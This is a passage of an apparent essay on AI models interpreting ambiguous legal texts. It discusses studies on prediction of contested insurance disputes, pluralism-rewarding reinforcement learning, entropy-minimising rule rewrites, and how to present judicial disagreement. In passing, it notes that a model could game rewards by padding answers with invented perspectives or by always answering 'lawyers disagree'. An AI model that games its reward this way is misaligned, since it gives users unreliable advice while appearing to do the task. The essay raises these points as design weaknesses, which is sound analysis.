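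The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute. With the best prompt wording, GPT-4's probabilities could predict the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a program that always answers "covered". In one dispute, an artist's bathtub cracks and leaks paint through the floor, and the policy covers water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered. Most of the 15 models had little or no training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument rests on that stage of training. Current chatbots would probably do better.

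Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that better consistency wouldn't be enough. They separate a reliability gap, where small changes flip the answer, from an epistemic gap, where the method measures the wrong thing. A survey asking people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun is could give a very repeatable figure, but it wouldn't measure the sun's temperature. A model that always gives the same verdict on a disputed clause has closed at most the reliability gap.

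### What "ambiguity collapse" means

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term ambiguity collapse for cases where a word has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the argument through which people usually settle the meaning. They see three ways this differs from people and institutions picking interpretations. Models are cheap to use and always available, so one tendency affects a vast number of questions. Users are more likely to treat a model's output as final. And a chatbot's interpretation usually lacks the author, reasons and way to appeal that come with a court's.

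The paper divides the possible harms into those that affect the process of thinking and those that affect the answer itself. In the first group, the tenant doesn't weigh the two readings of "reasonable", a law student who relies on the model never learns to, and the power to decide what the word means moves from courts to the company that trained the model. In the second, the answer may leave out the landlord's reading, force a borderline case into a yes or a no, or present a value judgment, such as ranking privacy above convenience, as the plain meaning of the word.

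The remaining harms appear when many people use these systems. An early interpretation can become the default because later documents copy it. People may lose their tolerance for open questions. Chatbots may give different meanings to a vague word that groups had shared, or a precise definition may break up a coalition that depended on the vagueness. If every system interprets a word the same way, the alternatives gradually disappear, which the paper calls monoculture.

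Suppose 1,000 tenants have the same dispute over 18 hours' notice. If each asks a different lawyer, about 600 will hear that the notice was too short and 400 that it was enough. If they all ask one model that has learned to commit to the majority view, all 1,000 will hear that it was too short. If the courts then rule that it was enough, all 1,000 will have had bad advice. Lawyers use chatbots too, so a later survey of the profession might find a 90–10 split instead of 60–40, even if no one had produced a new argument. A developer who used that survey as an answer key would train the next model on opinions that the previous one had shaped.

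Users don't necessarily benefit from differences between models. Rizner and Krzus, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave five frontier systems identical cases in which breaking a contract and paying damages would be cheaper than performing it. The systems' rates of advising breach differed by as much as 96 percentage points. A client who consults only one system gets only one view of what a contract is.

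*Ambiguity Collapse* is a conceptual paper and doesn't measure how often these harms occur. It also accepts that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. Its strongest practical suggestion comes from content moderation, where a system can check a post against several paraphrases of the same policy and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. The same method could flag disputed legal questions, but it would miss many. Repeating the question would have flagged only 53 of the 500 split appeals for Claude 3.5, although paraphrasing might catch more.

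### Rewarding a model for covering the range of views

Training can also directly reward an answer for Overton pluralism, which means setting out the reasonable views within the Overton window rather than choosing one. The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, built a version of GRPO, called OP-GRPO, that rewards this pluralism.

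The model writes a list of perspectives and then a summary for the reader. A small program compares the list with a stored set of reference perspectives and pairs each one with at most one reference, so that repeating a view in different words doesn't count twice. The reward is

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format,

where coverage is the share of references that the list matches, uniqueness is the share of listed perspectives that are distinct from one another, and format is worth up to 0.2. (In training, the first two terms rise in steps.) Suppose there are five references, and the model lists four perspectives. Three match, and the fourth nearly repeats one of them. Coverage is 0.6 and uniqueness is 0.75, so the two terms add up to 0.9 + 0.225 = 1.125.

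The references came from a collection of everyday moral situations, each with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. Fu and colleagues measured coverage on test situations by how strongly a model's answer implied each reference, on a scale up to 100. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers for qualities such as clarity and depth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged coverage on a separate benchmark of social and political questions.

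| Model | Coverage of the references (0–100) | GPT-5.4's grade (out of 5) | Separate benchmark (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 4.37 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after OP-GRPO, not told to | 47.2 | 4.73 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 4.58 | 0.441 |

A small model can learn to give several views without a special instruction. The model beat GPT-5.4 where the references resembled its training data but did slightly worse on the separate benchmark, so part of its lead probably comes from learning what this collection's perspectives look like.

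The uniqueness term affects the length of answers more than their coverage. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter model covered the references almost as well (53.9, compared with 54.6 with the term, on situations with five references), but its answers kept getting longer as it padded the list to pick up more matches. Setting the weight on uniqueness too high reduced coverage to 43.7.

A more serious weakness for law is that the formula does not penalise a perspective that matches no reference. In the example above, adding an invented view that resembles none of the others leaves coverage at 0.6 and raises uniqueness from 3/4 to 4/5, so the reward rises slightly. An extra view does little damage in a discussion of whether to lie to a friend, but in a legal memo it could be a doctrine that no court has ever recognised. A legal version of the formula would need to subtract points for unsupported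 views.

Legal advice also needs a different boundary from the Overton window. The references for a legal question should come from the defensible set, the outcomes that accepted legal reasons can justify. Many people may think that a landlord can enter whenever the rent is late, even though the law may plainly forbid it. A reading that sounds strange to the public may have strong support in the cases.

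### Rewriting the rule instead

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* and try to eliminate the disagreement. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of their paper in 2026. They asked five models whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules, which were adapted from the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

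To improve the wording of a rule, they had one model judge each conversation under 12 interpretive strategies borrowed from law, such as reading words narrowly or reading them in light of their purpose. They measured disagreement as entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the share of the 12 interpreters that reach verdict y. An even split gives 1, a split of 11 to 1 gives 0.41, and unanimity gives 0. Another model then rewrote the rule, either by trying revisions repeatedly or through GRPO training with a reward for lower entropy and for staying close to the original text.

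This worked very well by its own measure. For a rule on minimising long-term risks to humanity, average entropy over 5,000 conversations fell from 0.337 to 0.016. Seven people checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the ones the researchers selected.

The revision did change some meaning, though, and interpreters agree more partly because one rule now requires less. The rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revised version requires only that it not promote or condone them. A response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the revised rule but may break the original. The paper's discussion describes this change the wrong way round.

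The lease example shows that the entropy reward doesn't depend on which answer is right. Replacing "reasonable notice" with either "24 hours' notice" or "12 hours' notice" eliminates disagreement about an 18-hour warning. Both revisions earn the full reward for consistency, but the landlord loses under the first and wins under the second. He et al. acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with what the rule's author intended, and that decision-makers sometimes value ambiguity.

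Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise the method for treating disagreement as noise when it may reflect several defensible moral positions. This criticism is fair when the model is applying somebody else's rule. A legal adviser has no power to amend the lease, so it should report disagreement about what "reasonable" means. An answer that substitutes 24 hours is wrong about what the lease requires. But someone drafting next year's lease, or a company writing rules for its own chatbot, can change the wording. It is useful for them to know that a clause will divide its readers, because they can then reword it to reduce the disagreement or leave it flexible on purpose.

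### Which dissent counts as reasonable

A model that reports disagreement needs a way to leave out mistaken views. Otherwise it will produce false balance, presenting two sides as comparable when almost no evidence or argument supports one of them.

A developer could require each view to have support in recognised authority, meaning a statute, precedent or established commentary that is still in force. A program that looks up each citation and checks whether it was later overruled would catch most invented minority views. But legal databases are so large that they contain some support for nearly anything. For example, the only support for a view may be one trial judge's 1974 ruling that conflicts with 50 later appeals decisions. The requirement also excludes good arguments that no court has heard yet, and many changes in the law begin with such arguments.

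Judges' votes are harder to manufacture. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme treated a 2–1 decision as a sign of a hard question. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used the same criterion to choose 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent shows that a competent person with the full record and a duty to decide properly reached the other result.

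Yet counting votes makes the answer depend heavily on who holds office. On a nine-judge court, one retirement can turn a 5–4 majority into a minority without any new argument. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains by seven votes to one. A model that gave each view space in proportion to its votes would have given an eighth of its answer to Justice Harlan's dissent, which now reads as much the better opinion. Some disputes may not show up in the votes at all, because the judges on a panel can happen to agree.

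The most demanding test is whether lawyers still hold a view after exchanging reasons. They answer separately, read one another's arguments and then answer again, which should remove most simple mistakes. This comes closest to what "reasonable disagreement" means, but it is expensive. Junior lawyers may also defer to a senior partner for reasons unrelated to the law, and stubborn people keep views they should have given up.

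Language models would make the exchange cheaper but are poor substitutes for the lawyers. In the *Jagged Judges* tests, pushback that changed verdicts nearly always made them less accurate on balance, so an exchange between models could easily remove the better view. The models may also never hold the minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essays for a mock Thai bar exam. Everyone gave similar marks on ten essays. The other five answered a question for which the marking rules don't specify how to mark a candidate who reaches the right conclusion without citing a decisive section. On the essays this gap affected, two examiners gave 6 to 8 out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2.

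None of the 26 models reproduced the third examiner's reading, and 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range. This evidence comes from one exam question and one dissenting examiner, who may simply have been harsh. But the rules allowed that reading, and a developer who had asked 26 models to list the reasonable views would have missed it. The models agreed with one another more than the examiners did, and a developer could easily mistake that agreement for a sign that the question was settled.

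A sensible combination would use authority to decide which views to include, and an exchange of reasons on a sample of questions to find out how many of those views are mistaken. Votes would then help forecast what a court will do, rather than to judge how good each argument is.

Training data must also include settled questions. If a developer rewards the model for reporting a split and trains it only on split cases, the model can get full reward by answering "lawyers disagree" every time. It would then express doubt even about a filing deadline. If many of the training questions are correctly labeled "settled", the model loses reward when it reports disagreement that doesn't exist.

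### Judicial dissents as a pattern

Courts already have a way to announce a decision and record disagreement with it. The majority decides who wins, and its judgment is binding. A judge who disagrees can write a dissent explaining why. The dissent changes nothing for the parties, but later lawyers can use it to find the weakest points in the majority's reasoning, and it sometimes persuades a later court.

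Several features of a judicial dissent would improve a model's answer. Readers of a dissent always know which side won. The dissent responds to the majority's reasons, which usually makes it more useful than a general remark that opinions differ. It also has a named author. A model can similarly name the court or judge who held the minority view, so that readers can check the attribution.

Dissents could also supply training references. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme estimate that about 13,000 federal appeals since 1950, each with a majority opinion and a dissent, meet the criteria for their dataset. A developer could use both opinions as references for a coverage reward like OP-GRPO's. An answer that gave only the majority's reasoning would score 0.5, and one that also gave the dissent's would score 1. The model may have memorised famous cases, and a summary may be unintentionally biased towards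 one side, so lawyers would need to check a sample.

### A worked example

Newsom consulted chatbots again in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). The federal sentencing guidelines for robbery added two levels to the seriousness of the offence if someone "was physically restrained". For a first offender at level 25, this raised the recommended sentence from 57–71 months to 70–87 months. Appeals courts disagreed about whether pointing a gun at a person, without touching or confining them, was enough. The First, Fourth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits had held that it was. The Second, Third, Seventh and others required something more physical.

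The US Sentencing Commission ended this split by amending the provision, effective 1 November 2025, to require physical contact or confinement. The answers below are therefore written for a hypothetical client in Florida in late 2024 who pointed a gun at a cashier but never touched her.

A one-sided answer might read:

> Yes, the increase applies. The cashier could not leave while the gun was pointing at her, so she was physically restrained.

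The prediction is right for Florida, and a binary verifier would give it a reward of 1. A more useful answer might read:

> The judge will almost certainly apply the increase (about 97%), because the Eleventh Circuit treats holding someone at gunpoint as physical restraint and its decisions bind trial judges in Florida. Nationally the question is unsettled. The best argument for the increase is that a gun stops a person from leaving as effectively as a locked door, and the guidelines mention tying, binding and locking up only as examples. The best argument against it, which the Second and Seventh Circuits have accepted, is that "physically" must add something to "restrained". The guidelines also punish the use of a gun separately, and nearly every armed robber makes the victim stay still. An appeal court is much less likely to help if you don't object at the sentencing hearing. Even if the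 judge applies the increase, you can ask for a shorter sentence, since the guidelines are only advisory. If you appeal, the notice is due within 14 days of the judgment.

The outcome in Florida could be predicted with near certainty, but the legal question was far from settled, and a single confidence figure would have hidden one of these facts. The client also learns that they should object, which the first answer gives them no reason to do.

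An automatic check could reward much of this answer, though not all of it.

| Part of the answer | What a check could compare it with | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law is settled | A dated list of appeals decisions | A dispute that no court has reached |
| Authorities | A case database | Whether a case really supports the point |
| Best argument on each side | The opinions of the courts that disagree | An argument better than any judge has made |
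| Forecast | The eventual ruling, using a proper scoring rule | Whether the court ruled for good reasons |
| Recommended course | Known deadlines and procedural steps | Whether the advice suits this client |

Comparing the arguments would need a model grader, but a program could do most of the rest. Suttle and Lillis give a model arguments from stronger and weaker advocates on each side of a hard case and measure how much the result depends on the advocate. A developer could add a similar test and withhold the reward if the model's report on whether the law is settled changed with the quality of the advocacy.

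The list of decisions needs a date because the correct label can change overnight. "The courts are split" was the correct answer to this question in October 2025, but a month later it was wrong for a new sentencing. A model that kept reporting the old split would give false balance, even though it could cite real cases.

### Clients who need a decision

A practising lawyer could object that clients pay for a decision, not an account of the disagreement, because a tenant has to either sue or not sue. There is a lot of truth in this. An answer that only lists two views is little better than the evasive answers that a careless rubric can teach. The answer should start with a definite recommendation.

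But the disagreement often changes which decision is best. Suppose the tenant's claim over the 18 hours' notice is worth $5,000, a trial would cost $1,500 whatever the result, and the landlord offers $2,000 to settle. If the tenant learns from the model only that the notice was too short, they will expect $3,500 from a trial and refuse. If the chance of winning is really 60%, a trial is worth 0.6 × $5,000 − $1,500 = $1,500 on average, so a tenant who is told about the dispute and those odds should take the offer.

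If the disagreement couldn't change what the client does, the model can leave it out or mention it in one sentence. Someone with a $40 parking fine probably doesn't want to hear about a conflict between two appeals courts. A lawyer drafting an appeal against the same fine would want every detail, so the right length depends on the user. A reward that always or never favors a full account of both sides would therefore be wrong for some users.

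Some people will also read only the first line, particularly if they have no lawyer and are already worried. For them, the first line could include the warning, for example "Take the offer, because a court could easily side with your landlord." From that sentence, the tenant gets a decision and learns that the law isn't certain.
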